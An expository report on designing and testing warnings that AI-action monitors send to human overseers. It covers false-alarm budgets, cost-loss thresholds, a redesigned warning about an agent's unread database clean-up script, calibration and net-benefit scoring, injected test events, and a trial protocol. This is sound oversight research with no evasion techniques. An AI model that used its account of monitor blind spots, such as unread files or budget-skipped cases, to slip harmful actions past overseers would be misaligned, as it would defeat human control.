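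| Allowed share of false alarms | False alarms per hour | Hidden vehicles detected | Average warning before the vehicle came into view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 107 | 88% | 1.7 seconds |
| 5% | 262 | 93% | 2.2 seconds |
| No budget (an earlier system) | 350 | 100% | 2.3 seconds |

A designer should state the limit on false alarms as a number per hour or per shift, as Xu and Sankar recommend, because a small percentage can still allow frequent alarms. In the study, a limit of 2% allowed a false alarm about every 34 seconds, and a limit of 1% allowed 58 an hour. These rates are very uncertain, because the recordings without a hazard lasted only about six minutes in total. No drivers took part, so the study doesn't show how many alarms a driver would tolerate.

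A budget also doesn't guarantee useful protection. When the listening car was moving, its own noise made hidden vehicles harder to detect, and the 2% setting detected only 29% of them.

To see what is lost when the budget sets the threshold for checking, suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a week, 10 of them harmful. A harmful action costs $10,000. Checking an action costs $10 and always reveals any harm. An action is therefore worth checking if its probability of harm is above a threshold of $10/$10,000, or 0.1%.

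| Monitor's rating | Actions | Harmful actions | Risk | Cost of checking them all | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 4 | 2% | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Low | 98,800 | 2 | 0.002% | $988,000 | $20,000 |

Given the stakes, the company should check the high and medium groups. If its staff can check only 200 actions a week, they have to skip the medium group, and its four harmful actions will cost the company $40,000. Checking that group would have cost $10,000, so the company loses a net $30,000 a week by skipping it. It should be willing to pay up to that amount for more reviewers or a better monitor.

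A budget can also be too large. If a harmful action did only $1,000 of damage, checking the medium group would cost $10,000 and prevent $4,000 of damage, so the staff shouldn't check it even if they had time.

It makes sense to budget warnings, since extra ones can make people less careful with all of them. But the company should record how many cases have high enough stakes to justify a warning but don't get one because of the budget. Otherwise, overseers may assume that an action is safe because they received no warning. When possible harms differ in size, reviewers should start with the cases where a check would prevent the most expected damage, not those where harm is most likely.

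Another option is to rank the cases and let people work down the list. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that had to find outbreaks and errors in up to five million data points a day. Threshold alerts produced tens of thousands of warnings daily. The reviewers stopped using them and inspected the data by hand, guided partly by the news. They also couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a quiet day or wrong thresholds.

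The new system ranked the data by how much they differed from what the reviewers expected. Over three months, three reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand. But the study had no control group. Some of the gain also came from a better display, since the full system was at least five times as fast as a basic version with the same ranking method. Recording more events also doesn't show how many important ones the reviewers missed. Joshi and colleagues left the reviewers to decide how far down the ranked list to go.

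### Whether to show only an action

The case for hiding the probability is that people use small probabilities badly. In LeClerc's test with extreme cold, only 19% of the players who saw a percentage used the special salt, compared with 55% of those who saw only a temperature. Very few players in the first experiment worked out a threshold from the costs. Someone with seconds to react has no time to do that, but an expert or a computer can do it once for everyone. In these games, a player who always followed the best advice would have beaten every group's average.

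But people didn't follow the advice. Without a probability, they couldn't tell a borderline recommendation from an urgent one, and repeated false alarms looked like mistakes. In LeClerc and Joslyn's later experiment, adding the probability to the advice improved both compliance and decisions. Advice is also based on a particular cost of acting and loss from not acting. A satellite operator whose maneuvers are unusually expensive can't adjust a plain instruction to move, but can compare a probability with their own threshold.

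*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) concludes from a series of studies that numerical probabilities help people, not just the highly educated, tell when they need to act. It adds that the format has to suit the decision. This fits the mixed results above, where a percentage helped on ordinary nights but not with a rare and extreme event.

The best way to present a risk depends on who makes the decision. If a system can act by itself and its designers know the consequences of acting and of not acting, it can apply the threshold without showing anyone a probability, as Starlink satellites do. A person who is free to refuse a recommendation should see the probability along with it. Hiding the probability removes a source of confusion, but it also takes away their best way to judge whether the advice suits their case.

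### One AI warning, redesigned

Suppose a company's AI agent is about to run a script that deletes old database records. A monitor can't open the script, and sends the overseer this warning:

> Risk 0.4%.

Losing customer records would cost about $50,000, and postponing the job until tomorrow would cost $500. Postponing is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%, so an overseer who knows the costs would let the job run. But reading the script would cost only $20. A better warning would make that option clear:

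> Read the clean-up script before you let this job run. The monitor examined the command, the database and your instructions, but could not open the script. The risk of losing customer records is 40 in 10,000 for jobs like this one, compared with the usual 1 in 10,000 for this agent's actions. In 9,800 of 10,000 such jobs, the script looks normal and the risk falls to about 4 in 10,000. In the other 200, it looks suspicious and the risk rises to 1,800 in 10,000. Reading the script takes 15 minutes, so start by 4:45 pm, because the job must start by 5 pm or wait until tomorrow. The average cost, including possible damage, is $50 if you read the script first, $200 if you run the job now and $500 if you postpone it. If the script looks suspicious, postpone the job. If nobody can read it in time, run the job.

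The $200 is 0.4% of $50,000. The $50 is $20 for reading the script, $10 for the 2% chance of having to postpone the job, and $20 for the risk that remains if the script looks normal. The possible results of the check also agree with the original figure, since 40 of 10,000 such jobs would be harmful, 36 of them among the 200 with a suspicious script and 4 among the rest.

Experiments support some parts of this warning better than others.

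| Element | Support |
|---|---|
| Recommended action together with a probability | Tested: better decisions than with advice alone |
| Reason for the recommendation | Tested in another form: explaining the threshold did not help. Naming the missing evidence is untested |
| Count instead of a percentage | Tested: no clear difference |
| Same denominator throughout | Inferred |
| Usual risk for comparison | Partly tested: a comparison alone prompts action, but showing both figures is untested |
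| What the monitor did and did not examine | Inferred from dilution. Satcat uses a similar label |
| How high the risk could go, and the next check | Inferred from the value of new evidence |
| Deadline and instructions if nobody can check | Inferred from the maneuver commitment point |
| Average cost of each option | Inferred: players who knew only the separate costs rarely combined them |

The complete warning is also untested and could be too long. An overseer with 15 seconds per decision might read only the first line, so that line contains the action and the missing evidence. The display could show the first two lines and keep the rest one click away. Sending the full version with every request would use up overseers' attention, so the company should reserve it for cases where a check could change the decision.

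To produce these figures, the developer would also need records of similar jobs, including what reviewers found when they read the scripts. Without such records, the warning should replace the counts with a statement that nobody has measured the risk for this kind of job. It could still include the unread script, the deadline and the effort needed to check it, which may be enough to persuade the overseer to open the file.

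## How to test whether a warning leads to better decisions

The redesigned warning about the clean-up script looks better than "Risk 0.4%", but nobody has tested it. A full test has three parts. Developers score the monitor's estimates against what happened. Researchers compare the decisions people make from the display with the best decisions anyone could make from it. The company then measures harm and workload while people use the warning in their normal work. A warning can do well on one part and badly on another.

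### How a calibrated warning can lose to a simple rule

Suppose an overseer handles 1,000 cases. A monitor assigns a 0.1% risk to 900 of them and a 20% risk to the other 100, and both figures are calibrated. Acting costs 1 and always prevents the event, which costs 100 if it occurs. Under the cost-loss rule, the overseer should act when the risk is above 1%.

| Policy | Cases acted on | Events not prevented (average) | Total cost |
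|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 20.9 | 2,090 |
| Always act | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Act on every high warning | 100 | 0.9 | 190 |
| Act on half of the high warnings | 50 | 10.9 | 1,140 |

An overseer who follows the warnings pays 190, less than a fifth of the cost of always acting. An overseer who ignores half of the high warnings pays 1,140, more than the cost of always acting, even though the monitor's estimates are the same in both cases. To do better than always acting, the overseer has to heed at least 58 of the 100 high warnings.

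Counting right and wrong decisions would hide this. Because events are rare, someone who never acts is right in 97.9% of cases, compared with 91.9% for someone who follows the warning, since 80 of the 100 high warnings are false alarms. A company that judged overseers by accuracy would therefore prefer never acting, which is the most expensive policy in the table.

### Scoring the estimate

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reviewed 32 ways of scoring medical predictions in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). They recommend a calibration plot, which compares stated risks with observed frequencies, and a measure of discrimination called AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random case with the event has a higher stated risk than a random case without it, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and about 0.94 for the monitor in the example.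 Developers also need the probability of detection (Pd), the share of events that the monitor detects, which is 20 out of 20.9 here, or 96%.

Van Calster and colleagues warn against measures that can give a better score to wrong probabilities than to right ones. Accuracy is usually one of these. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, 23% more had cancer than the model's estimates implied. Correcting the estimates improved every measure that reliably rewards true probabilities, but worsened most of the summary measures based on right and wrong classifications. A hospital that relied on accuracy might have rejected the correction.

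Developers should calculate each score separately for cases with good and poor evidence. Suppose the monitor couldn't open an important file in 60 of the 900 low-rated cases, and all of the 0.9 expected events are among those 60. The 0.1% figure is still calibrated for the 900 cases together, but the real risk is 1.5% in those 60 and practically zero in the rest. Acting on the 60 would cost 60 and prevent an expected loss of 90. Developers would miss this if they looked only at the overall figures.

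As with satellite maneuvers, overseers who act on a warning can't learn how the case would have ended if they hadn't. If they act on all 100 high warnings, the 20% estimate will look far too high. Developers can avoid this by first having the monitor record its estimates without showing them to overseers.

### Net benefit

Neither calibration nor discrimination accounts for the harm mistakes cause. Medical researchers address this with a measure called net benefit, which weighs false alarms against prevented events. In an example from *Decision curve analysis*, one model for predicting prostate cancer discriminated better than another, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor couldn't tell from those facts alone which model to use.

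For n cases and a threshold t, the formula is:

Net benefit = (true alarms)/n − (false alarms)/n · t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the number of true alarms that one false alarm cancels out. At a threshold of 1% it is 1/99, because acting on a real event saves 99 and acting on a harmless case wastes 1. Per 1,000 cases, net benefit is 19.2 for following the monitor, 11.0 for always acting, 9.6 for following half of the high warnings and zero for never acting. Multiplying these by 99 gives the savings over never acting shown in the table.

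*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that two comparisons are enough to judge a model. Using the model is better than never acting if the event rate among flagged cases is above the threshold, and better than always acting if the event rate among unflagged cases is below it. The same comparisons work for an overseer's decisions. The overseer who ignores half of the high warnings leaves 950 cases alone, and 1.15% of them end in an event. That is above the 1% threshold, so always acting would be better.

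The ovarian model passes both comparisons at a threshold of 10%. Of the 578 women it rated above 10%, 414 had cancer, compared with only 20 (6.3%) of the 316 it rated lower. So even its uncorrected estimates would help surgeons decide who needs the more extensive operation. Doctors in different countries preferred thresholds from 5% to 40%, so Van Calster and colleagues calculated net benefit across that range. A company that is unsure how much damage a harmful action would do can also calculate net benefit across a range of thresholds.

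### Comparing decisions with the best ones available

To find out whether people use a warning well, researchers need to know how well anyone could use it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that an experiment can show a decision to be flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know which actions they can take, how their decisions will be scored, how common the event is and how the display relates to the event. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants all this information. Researchers should also score each decision by what the participant knew when making it, not by the outcome.

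Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, turn these ideas into a scale that runs from a baseline to a benchmark. The baseline is the best result an ideal decision-maker can achieve without seeing the display, and the benchmark is the best result they can achieve when they see it. In the worked example, the baseline is a cost of 1,000 and the benchmark is 190. The difference, 810, is the value of the information. The overseer whose total cost is 1,140 does worse than the baseline, so that total gives no evidence that the warning helped.

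Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate how much an ideal player would gain from using the forecast, which can expose a badly designed experiment. Wu and colleagues imagine a game in which players decide whether to salt a parking lot. Each player earns $1 per decision, minus a penalty for mistakes. An ideal player would earn an average of 92 cents without the forecast and 94.3 cents with it. If real players ignored the forecast, it might be because reading it would earn them only about two cents more per decision.

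The method also splits people's losses into belief loss, which comes from failing to tell dangerous cases from safe ones, and optimization loss, which comes from choosing a poor action given what one believes. Suppose an overseer acts on 75 of the 100 high warnings and has a total loss of 665, which is 475 more than the benchmark. If the overseer thought the other 25 cases were safe, the 475 is a belief loss, and a clearer display might help. If the overseer knew that their risk was 20% but didn't think it was worth acting on, the 475 is an optimization loss. The display was clear, but the overseer needed help deciding how high a risk should be before acting. Researchers can't tell these two losses apart from yes-or-no decisions alone, so they should also ask overseers to estimate the probability of danger.

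Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction for people who receive advice from an AI system. People can follow the advice too often or too rarely, or follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments:

- In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from combining the two. The experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI system.
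- In a test with law school admission questions, the original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI system. Over-reliance turned out to cost little. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers to the wrong questions.
- In a test of predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no.

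The second result matters when redesigning a warning, because telling overseers to trust a monitor less would not help if their difficulty is knowing when it is wrong.

Later work measures what a person and an AI system can add to each other. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. Averaged over all the displays, that model reduced people's errors only slightly more than the other, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. When the display also highlighted what the model could add to people's judgment, that model reduced errors by 6.9 points and the other by 5.3.

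Because the researchers had designed the task so that one model would complement people, this result shows only that the method can work. They also applied the method to records of people judging whether videos were fake. The AI predictions alone contained about 65% of the information value available in the task. The decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%, so most of what the AI system could have contributed was lost in the final decision.

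*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise separates the loss people incur with AI assistance from the loss an ideal decision-maker would incur with the same information. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model as the decision-maker. The model reliably chose the best action when the researchers gave it the probabilities. When it had to estimate them itself, some of its remaining loss probably came from actions that didn't match its own estimates.

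*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of new information equals the average loss from sticking with the original action after receiving that information. In the worked example, the original action is to act every time. High warnings don't change that action, so all of the monitor's value comes from the 900 low-rated cases, where acting loses 1 and not acting loses 0.1 on average. Not acting in those cases reduces the loss by 0.9 per case, or 810 in total.

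Shah and colleagues tested whether information that improves a prediction also improves the decision, using chest X-rays that five radiologists each checked for five conditions. With an action threshold of 50%, the readings that most improved the AI model's prediction also tended to improve the decision (average correlation 0.48). With a threshold of 17%, the correlation was about zero. With a threshold of 83%, 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition had no estimated value for the decision. The radiologists knew just as much at each threshold. Similarly, an overseer who corrects a risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.9% has learned a great deal, but should still do nothing if the threshold is 1%.

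### How many real events a test needs

Suppose people respond correctly to 80% of real events with an old warning, and a designer hopes to raise this to 90%. A standard formula gives the number of events needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.9. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none. The answer is 196 events per group, or about 200.

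If 1 case in 10,000 is a real event, each group needs about two million cases. An overseer who reviewed 500 cases a day, 250 days a year, would take 16 years to review that many. Each group needs even more cases if each person handles several events, because someone who catches one event is more likely to catch the others. With five events per person and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's responses, each group needs about 360 events, or 3.6 million cases.

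Harmless cases are plentiful, so researchers can measure needless responses much sooner than missed events. But a display may reduce needless responses by making people ignore every warning, and researchers need real or simulated events to detect this.

### Adding test events

Airports test screeners with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports it and then reveals that it was a test. Anthropic used a similar method when it swapped a dangerous command into its testers' permission requests.

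If researchers add one test event to every 200 cases, each group needs only 40,000 cases to reach 200 events. But this makes harmful cases about 51 times as common. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, so they will probably seem more vigilant in the test than they normally are. Researchers can estimate this effect by giving some people many test events and others few. Alternatively, a company can add test events permanently, as airports do, so that the vigilance it measures is also people's normal vigilance.

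Test events also distort what people learn about the probabilities. Suppose 1,000 warnings each carry a calibrated risk of 0.4%, so about four of the cases are actually harmful. If researchers add five test events with the same warning, nine of the 1,005 cases will look harmful. Overseers may conclude that the monitor understates the risk by about half. Telling them after each test event that it was staged should reduce this error.

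The test events have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to recognize them. Researchers should also let the monitor score them as it would score real events. If every test event arrives with a high risk score, the test can't show how people respond to dangers the monitor misses. Adding some odd-looking but harmless cases stops people from treating anything unusual as a test.

### How field evidence can mislead

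The Epic Sepsis Model was one of the most widely used systems for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent check reported in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, it caught only 33% of cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. About seven false alarms for each true one might be acceptable for such a dangerous illness, so the missed cases are the more serious failing.

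The model's measured accuracy also depended on which predictions researchers counted. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model gave patients with sepsis a higher risk than patients without it 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Developers could likewise credit an AI monitor for flagging a command after the user had begun to question it, so they should score only the warnings that come early enough to help.

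A study of another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), compared patients by how quickly staff responded to their alerts. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff responded within three hours than when they didn't, a relative reduction of 18.7% after adjustment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* treats this as rare evidence that an AI alert can improve outcomes. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias, because prompt and slow responses may have involved different patients and different shifts.

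An example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose half of the alerts come on well-staffed shifts, where 13% of patients die and staff respond promptly to 80% of alerts. The other half come on understaffed shifts, where 19% die and staff respond promptly to 20%. Even if a prompt response has no effect on any patient's survival, 14.2% of patients with prompt responses will die, compared with 17.8% of the others. This gap of 3.6 points is slightly larger than the one in the study. The bias could also make prompt responses look worse than they are, since staff may respond fastest to the sickest patients. Finding out whether prompt responses save lives therefore requires a comparison that doesn't depend on how staff choose to respond.

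### What randomized trials have found

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that people often oversee decisions too consequential to randomize. Researchers can still randomize who receives a warning and leave the decision to the person in charge.

The SCREEN trial tested sepsis alerts with about 60,000 adults in five Saudi hospitals. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes how the researchers divided 45 wards into nine sets of five. They masked the alerts in every ward for the first two months, then switched them on in one more set every two months, in random order. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that patients in wards with alerts were significantly less likely to die in hospital within 90 days.

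This is much stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison, because staff didn't choose which wards had alerts. But the alert used a simple rule with three criteria, not an AI model. The hospitals also trained staff and required them to acknowledge each alert, so the trial tested all of these measures together. More wards had alerts as time went on, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the alerts from other changes between 2019 and 2021, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

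The trial also shows why researchers should measure a warning's side effects as well as the harm it is meant to prevent. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* lists possible side effects, including overuse of antibiotics and more infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. Similar side effects of an AI warning would be postponed jobs and attention taken from other work.

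*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which an AI model analyzed heart recordings and alerted physicians to patients at high risk of dying. The trial met its primary outcome.

Many studies don't measure outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts, of which only three looked at what happened after hospitals started using them. In one of these, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. Faster treatment is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but in other trials, hospital alerts changed what staff did without clearly improving survival.

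### A protocol for an AI warning

The warning about the unread clean-up script could go through all three tests. In that example, reading the script first cost $50 on average, and running it unread cost $200.

The company first runs the monitor silently on 10,000 such jobs and checks afterwards whether any records went missing. If the 0.4% estimate is calibrated, about 40 jobs should be harmful, and a count below 28 or above 52 would cast doubt on it. The developers also check how many harmful scripts the monitor rated as safe.

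The next step is a short exercise with invented jobs. Overseers learn the costs, see one of the two displays, estimate the risk and choose what to do. Researchers compare these choices with the best available ones and find out whether mistakes come from the estimate or the choice. If the new display does no better in this exercise, the company should revise it before going further.

A trial in normal work could then look like this:

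| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Groups | 90 overseers see "Risk 0.4%" and 90 see the redesigned warning |
| Assignment | Random by person, or by team if colleagues work closely together |
| Duration | 12 weeks, with four of these warnings a day, or 240 per overseer |
| Test events | Harmful scripts that software prevents from running: two for half of each group and ten for the other half |
| Main measure | Average cost per real warning, including reading time, postponed jobs and damage |
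| Other measures | Test scripts stopped, harmless jobs postponed, time spent, and changes between the first and last four weeks |

Each group gets 540 test events. If responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, these events provide about as much information as 210 independent ones, enough to detect a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of events that overseers stop. If the true shares are closer to 50%, the trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 13 points or more, so the company should run a small pilot before setting the sample size. If overseers with ten test events stop a larger share than those with two, overseers are probably less vigilant in normal work than the overall result suggests.

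The company shouldn't judge the warning by actual damage alone. Each group would have only about 84 real harmful scripts, and with $50,000 at stake each time, chance could easily shift the difference between the groups by $20 per warning. Estimating the cost from the share of scripts that overseers read gives a steadier result. If they read 60% with the old warning and 75% with the new one, the average cost per warning falls from $110 to $87.50.

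That calculation assumes that the scripts overseers skip are as risky as the ones they read. But overseers may skip some because they wrote them and know they are safe. To check, a reviewer who doesn't know which display the overseer saw should read a random sample of the skipped scripts.

The company should write down what counts as failure before the trial starts. The redesigned warning fails if it doesn't clearly lower the average cost compared with the old one, or if an early improvement has disappeared by the last four weeks. It should also have to beat a simple rule under which software blocks every such job until someone has read the script, at an average cost of $50. Overseers can do better only if they know which scripts are safe to skip. If they could correctly skip 30%, for example, the average cost would fall to $44. If the average cost with the new warning were $87.50, it would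 be an improvement on the old one, but the company should still make reading compulsory.
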